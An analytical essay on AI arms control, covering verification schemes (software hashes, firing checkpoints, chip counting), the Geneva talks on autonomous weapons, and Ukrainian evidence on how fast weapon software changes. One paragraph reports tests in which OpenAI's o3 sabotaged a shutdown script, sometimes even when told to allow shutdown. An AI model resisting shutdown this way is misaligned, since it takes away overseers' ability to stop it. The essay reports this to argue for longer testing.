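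So far these are only the department's goals. As recently as 2025, McNamara and colleagues found no department-wide process for fast software updates. The United States also had aims besides speed. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees in Congress wrote AI oversight into their versions of the 2026 defence bill. They told the department to adopt commercial AI, but also to develop rules for governing it and set up teams to assess the models.

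### The case against AI arms control

Hegseth does not discuss arms control in his memorandum, and an official could carry out every order in it while favouring a limit on, say, missile launchers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank.

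Like Gray, they think arms races are about politics. In their view, the United States and China compete in technology because they want different world orders, so an agreement about the technology would not end the rivalry. They argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. One is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold the United States to a treaty while the Communist Party would let China ignore it. The other is that China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

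Dodge and Hochberg do not think verification could solve this. The same model can draft a contract or write fraudulent emails, and an inspector would find the same machines in the same building either way. They see no way to inspect or cap the things that matter, such as computing time, engineers and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

Instead of an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the means to compete, including chips, the tools for making them, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that this kind of control has a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten is possible with strict enforcement. Meanwhile, they want the United States to go "as quickly as possible". They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing their arguments about verification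 and supply, and say the section's ideas came from a conversation between one of them and the model.

Their historical evidence is weaker on verification than on enforcement. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but add that the other parties knew about them and lacked the will to act, so neither better inspection nor weapons that were easier to count would have helped. Versailles also differs from an agreement between the United States and China because the victors imposed it on the loser. Their claim that China plans to cheat on AI rests on Chinese conduct in trade and on what other governments did with earlier treaties. They cite no Chinese document or decision that shows such a plan.

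Both cases treat verifying an agreement as close to impossible, but they also depend on keeping advanced chips from China, which requires similar monitoring. If the United States can track chips well enough to do that, it should be able to count at least some of them for an agreement. Stopping a shipment is easier than finding out what chips do inside a rival's data centre, but a treaty could start with the number of chips, and some military limits would not involve AI models at all.

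The most damaging reply to Dodge and Hochberg comes from their own examples. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. They also think that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the outputs of Western ones. If so, each new American model helps its rivals improve, and faster releases help them sooner. Dodge and Hochberg would say that this shows how badly governments enforce the present controls, which may be right for chips. But it is harder to see how a company could sell a model to millions of people and stop a determined government from learning anything from its answers.

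Even if the controls work, with a half-life of five years they will lose three-quarters of their effect in ten. The leading country therefore has some reason to want limits while it is still ahead, as Britain did when it sought a naval agreement with Germany between 1905 and 1912. Dodge and Hochberg can fairly answer that the Germans saw what Britain was doing and refused.

Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge one danger in going fast. They describe tests in 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They think this makes it more important to stop the technology spreading. The results are also a reason to test a model for longer than 30 days before connecting it to weapons.

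Governments have not settled on either position. In July 2025 China published a plan for international cooperation on AI and proposed a new organisation to oversee it. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. Their own government is less pessimistic. In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, the US raised the prospect of a "decent peace" that China could also accept, which Dodge and Hochberg dismiss as empty.

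In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. The company then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release for a time, as Dodge and Hochberg recount in the journal version of their paper. They favour this kind of denial but found the order vague and thought no advanced model could meet the standard behind it. Withholding models from the public is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's target, because the 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public.

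### Whether a lead grows or fades

Huntington's case depends on leads disappearing quickly, while Dodge and Hochberg's depends on the United States keeping a lead for years. Suppose Blue and Red start with equally effective drones, and Blue makes its drones 10 percent more effective every month while Red takes two months to do the same. If each improvement builds on the last and neither side can copy the other, Blue's drones will be 1.8 times as effective as Red's after a year and 3.1 times as effective after two. Blue would lose a great deal by agreeing to stop, and Red would have more and more reason to hide what it has, or to fight before the gap widens further.

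If Red can instead copy everything Blue does after a delay of two months, Blue never gets more than 21 percent ahead. Each advantage disappears within two months, as Huntington expected, but by then Blue has a new one, so the two sides never become equal. Under Lanchester's square law, Red could offset a 21 percent lead by building 10 percent more drones, which would bring back the race in numbers that Huntington wanted to avoid.

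## The case for limiting what can still be observed

A cap on the number of drones would stop Red from doing this. Those who think restraint is still possible favour such limits, which apply only to what outsiders can check and let each side write whatever code it likes.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre compared agreements that had worked with others that had failed, and concluded that states could restrict some, but not all, military uses of AI. They had explained their reasoning at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre doubts that the present competition counts as an arms race.

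### When states accept limits

In Lamberth and Scharre's account, states must both want an agreement and be able to make it work. How much they want one depends on how useful the weapon is and how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but the states that own them find them too effective to give up. Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, which are less useful.

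An agreement also needs a clear rule, and simple bans have usually held up better in war than rules with exceptions. It helps if only a few states have to join. Each must be able to obey the rule and to tell whether the others are obeying it. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. If a drone mistook a bus for a tank, retaliation could end an agreement in the same way.

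The fear that a rival will respond in kind seems to matter more than whether an agreement is legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This is a good reason to limit only what others can observe, since a state that breaks a rule in secret need not fear retaliation.

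AI meets few of these conditions. Many countries and companies have it, a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and armed forces expect a great deal from it. Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all military AI to banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. But governments of that period did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held. The laser ban sets no limit on a laser's power, and armies lost little by accepting it because they can still use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

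Better drone software is a much less promising target for a ban. Code that helps a drone find the right target is useful and not especially cruel, and it may spare some bystanders. The main reason to limit it is the arms race it might cause. States have sometimes accepted limits for that reason, but they would probably rather give up some of their drones than stop improving them.

### Five things to limit

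An agreement could apply to at least five things other than the quality of the code.

| Object of the limit | What others would observe | Who would observe it | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in a named function, such as firing | Which parts of a machine can send the order to fire | Inspectors with access to those parts | Installing different software after they leave |
| Behaviour near other forces | How close an uncrewed ship comes, and how it signals | Crews of nearby ships | Changing the behaviour by update just before a crisis |
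| Number, size, range or payload of machines | The machines, their launchers, bases and factories | Satellites for large machines, inspectors for small ones | Hiding small drones, or arming commercial ones |
| Large tests and exercises | Many machines operating together outdoors | Satellites, radio interception, invited observers | Rehearsing in simulation or in small groups |
| Computing power for training | Chips, data centres and records of training runs | Chip makers, cloud companies, inspectors | Smuggling chips, stealing models, training more efficiently |

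Physical limits are attractive partly because hardware limits what code can achieve. Suppose Red has 100 attack drones that destroy themselves on impact, and with today's software 40 of them would hit their targets. Perfect software would raise this to 100, and no update could raise it further. A drone that can fly only 20 kilometres will not reach an air base 200 kilometres away, however well it navigates. The pessimists' difficulty was not knowing how good a rival's code might become. If an agreement fixes the number, range and payload of Red's drones, Blue can assume that the code is perfect and still know the most damage they could do.

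This works less well for machines that survive their missions, such as jamming aircraft, because better code might let each one fly many more missions. The choice of targets also matters, since 100 hits on air-defence radars would do more harm than 100 hits on trucks. A cap on numbers does not make the two sides equal. If Red's drones always hit and Blue's hit 40 percent of the time, Blue still has to improve its own code or its defences.

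Physical limits also give more warning. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, wanted verification good enough to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adopted this as the goal for checks on AI. In the earlier Lanchester example, Red needed 41 extra drones to gain as much as it did from one software update. If its factory makes five a week, building them would take just over eight weeks, and inspectors visiting monthly would have a chance to notice. The update could take effect overnight. Negotiators worry about breakout, a sudden move beyond agreed limits that gives one side an advantage before the other can respond, and a fast breakout is much easier with code.

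Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Several Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missiles, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder. A ban is also easier to check than a cap, since a single armed drone is enough to prove a violation. But it is probably too late for such a ban. Lamberth and Scharre note that states find it easier to give up weapons they do not yet rely on, and armies now rely heavily on small drones.

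Uncrewed warships, long-range drones and their launchers are better candidates for limits. They are larger and fewer, so a state could count many of them with its own satellites, sensors and signals interception, known as national technical means. The SALT treaties of the 1970s relied on these means and did not require inspectors to visit missile sites.

Some limits on use are much easier to check than others. As Lamberth and Scharre concede, outsiders could hardly tell whether a state was honoring a promise to keep AI out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons. A government might keep the promise anyway, because it has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. But if states agreed how armed uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, any crew nearby could see a violation, whichever algorithm steered the ship.

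A limit on large exercises could make a state less confident in software upgrades that it had tried only in simulation, so its leaders might be less tempted to gamble on them in a surprise attack. The limit would not reveal how good the state's code was, however, and untested weapons are more likely to malfunction. Requiring advance notice of exercises instead would avoid the risk of leaving weapons untested. The Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules, is a precedent. Under it, states are supposed to announce land exercises involving 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead.

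### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks inspectors could verify that no AI can fire a drone's weapon with access to much less than all of the drone's code, even though the forbidden program could be anywhere in it. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications, targeting and firing, each with its own software. Inspectors need to establish whether an AI in any of these subsystems can send an order to the one that fires.

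The states would first agree which functions AI must not control. The drone's owner would then divide its subsystems into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay closed. The firing subsystem would be in a verification zone. The operating system and anything else the owner wanted to keep secret would be in quarantine zones, and inspectors would assume those parts were full of AI.

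Next, the inspectors would read the firing software and trace every route by which an order to fire could reach it. The drone would fail if an order could come from a quarantine zone, because an AI might be sending it. It would pass if orders could come only from a person, through other parts the inspectors had examined. To make the inspection easier, engineers could send all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts some and blocks the rest. It might let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block any command from that AI to fire. Engineers could also leave out the wire between the navigation and firing subsystems.

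The scheme's great advantage is that inspectors never have to see or understand the target-recognition model. They would still see some code, and how much that would help an enemy is a separate problem. Mittelsteadt admits that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, so the method would mostly have to wait for new designs. He points out that arms control has required slow technical changes before. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and expected to need until 2023 to destroy its stockpile.

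The check would be weaker evidence of human control than it appears. An inspector could confirm that the order to fire came from a button, but not how carefully the operator would think before pressing it. Someone who approved every target within a second of the AI proposing it would satisfy the rule. Blue would also not learn from the inspection how effective Red's drones were.

Mittelsteadt also describes a cruder check, in which inspectors look for AI chips without reading any code. He expected most systems with AI to contain specialized chips soon, which would make them easy to identify. The method suits large, expensive machines better than small drones, which might run their AI on an ordinary processor. AI chips are also common in phones now, so finding one in a drone would prove little.

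### What a matching fingerprint proves

A serious weakness of these inspections is that the owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt's main remedy is a cryptographic hash, a string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same string. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the string has 64 characters. The word "hello" produces one that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. There is no practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find a second file that produces the same string. An inspector could therefore keep a hash of the approved software and use it to recognise that software later, without keeping a copy.

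Suppose Red declares that its drones run version 4 of their firing software, which requires a person to approve each shot. On 1 March inspectors hash the software on a drone, and the result matches version 4. On 2 March Red installs version 5, which can fire without approval. The inspectors return on 1 September, but Red reinstalled version 4 the night before, so the hashes match again. Both results are correct, but Red broke the agreement for almost six months between the inspections.

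Continuous checking could close this gap. Mittelsteadt suggests a device on each drone that would hash the software from time to time and transmit the result. It would have to hash the code that was running, because Red could keep a spare copy of version 4 on board to produce the right answer. The observer would need to send a new random number each time for the device to hash with the code, so that Red could not replay an old answer. Both sides would also have to agree on how to interpret a missed transmission, since a drone might be broken, out of range or hiding from an enemy.

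A false alarm could be dangerous. Lamberth and Scharre worry that a state might install an ordinary improvement on the eve of a conflict, set off an alert and convince its rivals that it was breaking the agreement. Such alerts would be common, because fixing a typo changes a hash as completely as installing a new targeting model does. If Red updated its drones every two weeks, observers would receive 26 alerts a year, most of them probably about permitted changes.

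Using hashes only in the verification zones would make this manageable. The firing software and its checkpoint are short programs that have little reason to change, so Red could leave them alone and update its navigation and target recognition as often as it liked. Engineers could also put the fixed code in read-only memory or build it into a chip, as Lamberth and Scharre suggest. To change it, Red would then have to open each drone and replace a part, which would take much longer than sending an update and might break an inspector's seal. This is probably the most promising proposal for checking software, because it makes cheating slow again.

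For code that does need to change, the owner could keep a tamper-evident log. Each entry would contain the date, the hash of the new version and the hash of the previous entry. If Red later deleted the entry for version 5, the next entry would no longer match the one before it. Red could hide the deletion by rewriting every later entry, so it would have to send the other side the latest hash each time it added an entry. It could also install software without logging it, unless the drone was built to run only code in the log. Even a perfect log would show only how often Red updated its drones, not how much they had improved.

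Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic signals a computer gives off while running and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used a similar method to detect malware and succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. A drone would be harder to monitor because radar jammers, power lines and ageing circuits could alter the signals.

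### Counting chips

Chips are physical objects, and training the largest AI models takes thousands of them running for weeks. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled 90 percent of the market for the equipment used to make advanced chips. A limit on computing power therefore meets one of their conditions unusually well, because it needs the cooperation of only a few governments.

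Lamberth and Scharre cite Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to check what the chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in its memory, and the owner would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would later examine some of the chips and check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble a large number in secret.

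Random inspection of chips is much better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose a state has 10,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors choose 30 chips at random, they have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of these. If the run needs only ten chips, the chance falls to 3 percent. A cap on computing power could therefore restrict the largest general-purpose models, which might plan operations or find weaknesses in computer networks, but it would have little effect on a small recognition model for a drone.

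A fixed cap would also weaken over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy at labelling images halved every nine months. At that rate, in three years a state could match today's performance with a sixteenth of the computing power. Limits on training also would not stop a state from copying a finished model, which takes far less computing power to run than to train. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original.

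Much of what Lamberth and Scharre recommend on chips is one-sided rather than mutual. They want the United States to restrict China's production of advanced chips and keep its own companies dominant, so that the US government can control who gets large amounts of computing power. On this point they are close to Dodge and Hochberg. A mutual cap would be much harder to negotiate, because the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors check its own data centres.

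### Agreements that need no inspectors

Some agreements work because each side benefits from keeping them, whether or not it can check on the other. Two navies whose uncrewed ships operate in the same waters both want to avoid a collision that leads to shooting. Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It could specify how uncrewed vessels should behave near other ships, how an armed one should signal before using force, and whom to call after an accident. If a faulty ship rammed a rival's frigate, its owner could explain that nobody had ordered an attack, and the rival would have some reason to believe it.

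States could also agree on minimum tests before they put AI into a weapon. Each would benefit from its own compliance because its weapons would fail less often, though a government in a hurry might still skip the tests. The United States has published ethical principles for military AI and a political declaration on its use, and Lamberth and Scharre think such statements can shape what other states regard as normal. But in his memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth favours fewer obstacles in testing, so the United States now sets a mixed example.

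These measures could reduce the risk of accidental war. They might also make worst-case planning a little less likely, if officials who meet regularly learn more about each other's intentions. None of them would stop a state from improving its weapons or building more of them.

### Where the talks stand

The main official talks are about autonomous weapons and take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to produce "a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Because the draft defines these weapons by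 function, it could cover one of two identical drones and not the other.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The agreed elements cover human judgment and control, the laws of war, ways to reduce risks, and responsibility when something goes wrong. In den Bosch did not mention inspections, or limits on numbers, range or computing power.

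In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised an earlier draft of the group's report for capturing much of what the parties agreed on, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Austria complained in September that a few delegations had then forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. China called for further work under a mandate that everyone could accept.

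The parties met again in November to decide what to do next. More than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes the last night of talks. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the delegates had a text that committed them to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

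The parties agreed to do this work over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the group still has to decide by consensus, Russia or the United States can block any text.

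Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The 66 parties that said they were ready to negotiate are just over half. They could agree on stronger rules without Russia and the United States, but those rules would not bind two of the countries whose weapons matter most. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted in the CNAS study, argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it.

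## How quickly and how visibly software changes fighting power

All sides of the argument assume that new software can quickly change what a weapon does, and that outsiders may not notice. The war in Ukraine is the best place to check this, because Russia and Ukraine attack each other almost every night and can count how many weapons get through.

### A sudden fall in interceptions

The Iskander-M is a Russian ballistic missile that climbs and then dives at several times the speed of sound. Ukraine's only defence against it is the American Patriot system, according to the Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). A Patriot radar tracks the missile, software predicts its path, and the battery fires an interceptor to meet it. The most capable interceptor, the PAC-3, has to hit the missile directly, so a late swerve by the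 missile can make the interceptor miss. A missile that accelerates sideways at ten times the force of gravity for two seconds ends up nearly 200 metres off its original course.

On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from about 37 percent in August to about 6 percent in September. The missiles flew a normal course until the end, when they dived steeply or shifted sideways. Army Recognition's *Russia upgrades Iskander and Kinzhal missiles to overwhelm Ukraine’s Patriot defense systems*, which summarises the newspaper's report, attributes the change to new guidance software rather than a new airframe. If that was right, missiles that looked the same as before became much harder to intercept within a month, which is very close to what the pessimists fear.

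However, the September figure rests on very few missiles. The analyst Marcus Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*, counted 188 Russian cruise and ballistic missiles that month, only about a fifth of them ballistic. Intercepting six percent of the ballistic missiles would mean stopping two. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* gives a very different count, with Ukraine stopping about a third of nearly 60 ballistic missiles over 30 days in August and September.

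Ukraine's trouble intercepting the missiles had also started months earlier. In May 2025 the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that Russia had modified its missiles with radar decoys and less predictable flight paths. According to TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported similar changes for April to June. Ukraine shot down only one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June, but seven of 13 on 9 July. If Russia did change its software, it probably began well before the month of poor interception results that made the news.

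### All or nothing

*Iskander*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, covers a longer period. Between January and the start of summer 2025, Ukraine intercepted 20 of 128 Iskanders and similar North Korean KN-23s, or 16 percent. From June to the end of September it intercepted 67 of 179, or 37 percent, the same rate the newspaper gave for August alone. From 1 to 24 October it intercepted 14 of 78, or 18 percent, which was about half the August rate but close to the rate before the summer.

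Interceptions were also concentrated in a few attacks. Ukraine stopped no missiles in 36 of the 50 summer attacks, while six attacks accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. In one of these six it shot down all eight missiles, and in another 17 of 27. A month without an attack like these would look like a collapse even if neither side had changed anything. If each attack independently had a 72 percent chance of losing no missiles, a month of 12 attacks would pass with no interceptions about 2 percent of the time. A month with two or three interceptions would be more common. Luck is therefore not the most likely explanation for September, but it is harder to rule out than a fall from 37 to 6 percent suggests.

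Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so many missiles were also aimed at places with none nearby. RUSI tried to allow for this by looking at places known to have a battery, such as Kyiv and Odesa. It still found a decline, but it had begun in about 2024.

The clustering makes planning difficult for Russia too. Suppose it fires four missiles at an important target and Ukraine intercepts 37 percent on average. If each interception were independent of the others, Russia would have only a 2 percent chance of losing all four. If Ukraine always stopped either all of them or none, the chance would be 37 percent. Russia can attack a Ukrainian target again the next night. But in a war with NATO it would need to destroy some targets early, and RUSI's analysts think even a limited defence could make Russia doubt it would succeed.

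### Why the missiles got through

One explanation is that Russia fires the missiles higher, so that they come down faster and more steeply. This gives the defenders less time and lets the missile turn harder, because the force it can get from the air grows with the square of its speed. A higher path also shortens the missile's range, which is consistent with many recent targets being within 150 to 200 kilometres of Russian-held territory. But most missiles can already fly more than one path, so this would take little or no new software. The PAC-3 has also hit much faster targets in tests, although Ukraine's older PAC-2 interceptors may struggle.

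Better decoys are another possibility. An Iskander can carry six in its base. To fool a PAC-3, a decoy has to detect the interceptor's narrow radar beam and quickly send back a convincing false signal. That depends largely on software, and probably on some knowledge of how the interceptor processes signals. RUSI's analysts thought improved decoys fitted the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper path did, but they had no concrete evidence for this explanation.

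They were least convinced that Russia was overwhelming Ukraine's defences by firing more weapons at once. On 29 October, Russia launched more than 700 drones and missiles, and Ukraine stopped none of the nine ballistic missiles among them. But Iskander missiles often hit places that no other weapon attacked the same night, and Ukraine seemed to do better against larger groups of Iskanders.

So new software might have been the main cause, a small part of it or no part at all. Ukraine had radar tracks, wreckage and help from the manufacturers, and it may know more than it has said, but outside experts with years of launch data could not settle the question. A rival assessing the same missile in peacetime would have none of this evidence. The episode suggests that performance can change within weeks, but does not establish that this happened. It is stronger evidence that a change is hard to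 explain, even for people whose lives depend on explaining it.

### Running out of interceptors

The interception rate recovered to about 25 percent in December, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*, and to nearly 40 percent in January 2026. This recovery suggests that Russia had not found a lasting answer to Patriot. Welsch suggested in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII* that a delivery of PAC-3 interceptors might explain the January figure. In April the rate was down to 17 percent, which Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*, linked to a shortage of interceptors after the United States used so many in its war with Iran.

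By June the interception rate was back at 41 percent. But over three large attacks, mostly on Kyiv, it fell from 44 percent on 15 June to 17 percent on 2 July and zero on 6 July. That drop was at least as steep as the one in September 2025, and Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* attributes it to dwindling interceptor stocks rather than to any changes the Russians had made to their missiles.

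In September, October and November, Ukraine intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 percent, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the country was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month. Russia was firing about 120 missiles a month, so 12 interceptors could have stopped at most 10 percent of them. Ukraine may have had interceptors left from earlier deliveries, and some of the promised ones were late. With so few interceptors, the 8 percent rate is almost no evidence about Russian guidance. Interceptors could still work when a defended city had them. Zelenskyy said defenders stopped 60 percent of the ballistic missiles in one September attack on Kyiv, as Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026) reported.

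Sources disagree even on the interception rate. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts it at only 10.2 percent for 2026. Welsch's monthly figures for the first half of the year are mostly two to four times as high, although he reports that his missile and drone data differ from CSIS's by only 1.6 percent. The two must be counting interceptions or grouping the missiles differently.

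In November 2025 Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, said that Raytheon and Lockheed Martin were working with Ukraine so that Patriot could intercept the upgraded missiles, according to Roaten's *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*. It is not publicly known whether they sent a software fix, and the recovery in January might reflect a fix, the new interceptors or both. Even if the Iskander's improvement was mostly software, part of the response will be hardware that is still to be developed. Militarnyi's *Hypersonic Missile Interceptors for Patriot* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the US Army agreed to put $660 million into developing a new Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 Edge.

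### A drone that left evidence

The Geran is a propeller-driven attack drone that Russia began making from an Iranian design, the Shahed. It flies hundreds of kilometres to a target and explodes on impact. Ukraine shoots down many of them, which gives analysts plenty of wreckage to study. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* uses this wreckage to trace how the drone changed over four years.

The clearest changes were in the satellite-navigation antenna. An antenna with several elements can cancel out Ukrainian jamming by comparing the signals each element receives. It can resist jamming from three directions with four elements and from seven directions with eight.

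| When | Origin | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Iran | 4 |
| Mid-2023 | Russia | 4 |
| January 2025 | China | 8, in a circle |
| March 2025 | China | 16, in two rings |
| June 2025 | China | 16, in a square |
| End of 2025 | Russia | 16, in three rows |

Anyone with a photograph of the wreckage could count the elements. Analysts could also track changes in the drone's communications. In November 2023 a Geran was found with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. By June 2025 almost all of them carried a standard version, and by the end of the year it was mounted inside the body. Analysts also saw failed experiments, such as a Starlink satellite terminal that was found on one drone in September 2024 but never became standard equipment.

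Seeing a drone's parts did not show how well they worked. By March 2024 other Russian weapons were using an eight-element antenna, and the Geran drone may have had it too. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February to 97 percent in May. An apparently Russian technical report blamed a flaw in the design of the antenna, which seems to have consisted of two four-element units placed side by side. Someone who only counted elements would have thought the drone had improved. In early 2026, when Gerans with 16 elements were already flying, a Ukrainian air force official claimed that jamming and similar methods still neutralised nearly half the drones in some attacks.

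Wreckage is also much less useful for finding changes in code. The software that combines the signals from the 16 elements could improve without any change to the antenna. Engineers might recover that software from a crashed drone if the memory survived and they could read it. A ballistic missile hits the ground at several times the speed of sound, so it would often leave them less to examine.

The strength of the airframe also limited what new parts could do. A jet engine roughly doubled the Geran's top speed, to 300 miles an hour, but the original airframe was not strong enough for hard manoeuvres at that speed. Russia had to design new airframes and reorganise its production lines, and the Geran-4 and Geran-5 appeared only in 2026. Satellites might be able to detect changes on that scale.

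### Two weeks to three months

The most quoted estimate of the update cycle in Ukraine comes from Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, who concluded in summer 2025 that both sides developed new drones and defences against drones on a cycle of two weeks to three months. David Axe reports this estimate in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, but does not describe any sample of updates or how anyone timed them. In the same article, the war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a cycle typically took a few months and sometimes a few weeks, for example when the Russians tried new radio frequencies to avoid jamming.

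*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Oleksandra Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, also describes cycles lasting weeks rather than months or years. It draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. Such interviews are good for learning what changed and why, but less good for measuring the average length of a cycle, because people may remember the quick fixes better than the slow ones.

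CSIS likewise measures the Geran's cycle in weeks, but "months" seems a better description. Its most precise evidence is a drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after workers installed its satellite receiver. This shows that a finished drone could reach the front within a week, but not how long it took to notice a problem and design the part. New antennas appeared two to three months apart in early 2025, and the modem took about a year and a half to go from a taped-on box to a part found in nearly every drone.

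All these estimates mix software with hardware and tactics. Changing a radio's frequency may require only a new setting or a new circuit board. In 2023 small Ukrainian drones mainly used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side's jammers could cover that whole range along the entire front. Software accounted for some of that change, but much of it came from new radios.

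The estimates also come from small, cheap drones in a war whose operators see the results the same day and can message the manufacturer. They should not be applied to Patriot, to fighter aircraft or to any force at peace. Axe puts the American equivalent for drones at three or four years.

### What slows software down

Testing is probably the largest obstacle. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the Pentagon designed its test ranges and certification checklists for hardware that stays the same. Two of the three ran the Pentagon's operational testing office, so they are hardly neutral, but they know the problem well. A weapon that shares data with a dozen others also needs testing with all of them, since one bad interface can cause failures elsewhere. A force that produces an update every two weeks and needs six weeks to test each one will always have three versions waiting. It can slow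 down, test less or let soldiers find the faults. Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models would push it towards the last two.

AI tools now write code and generate test cases, which shortens some of these steps. Schmidt and colleagues expect these tools to also give testers more work, because somebody has to check the generated code. Simulations can replace some live trials, but only if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

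The Geran's makers can skip much of this because they may lose only one drone if an experiment fails. CSIS lists several reasons why American manufacturers usually cannot, including rules that require a formal proposal for each change to a weapon already in service and standards that treat commercial parts as a risk. Most of these rules have a sensible purpose. A fault in Patriot's software could leave a city undefended, so an air-defence crew has good reason to want more proof than a drone unit does before installing an update.

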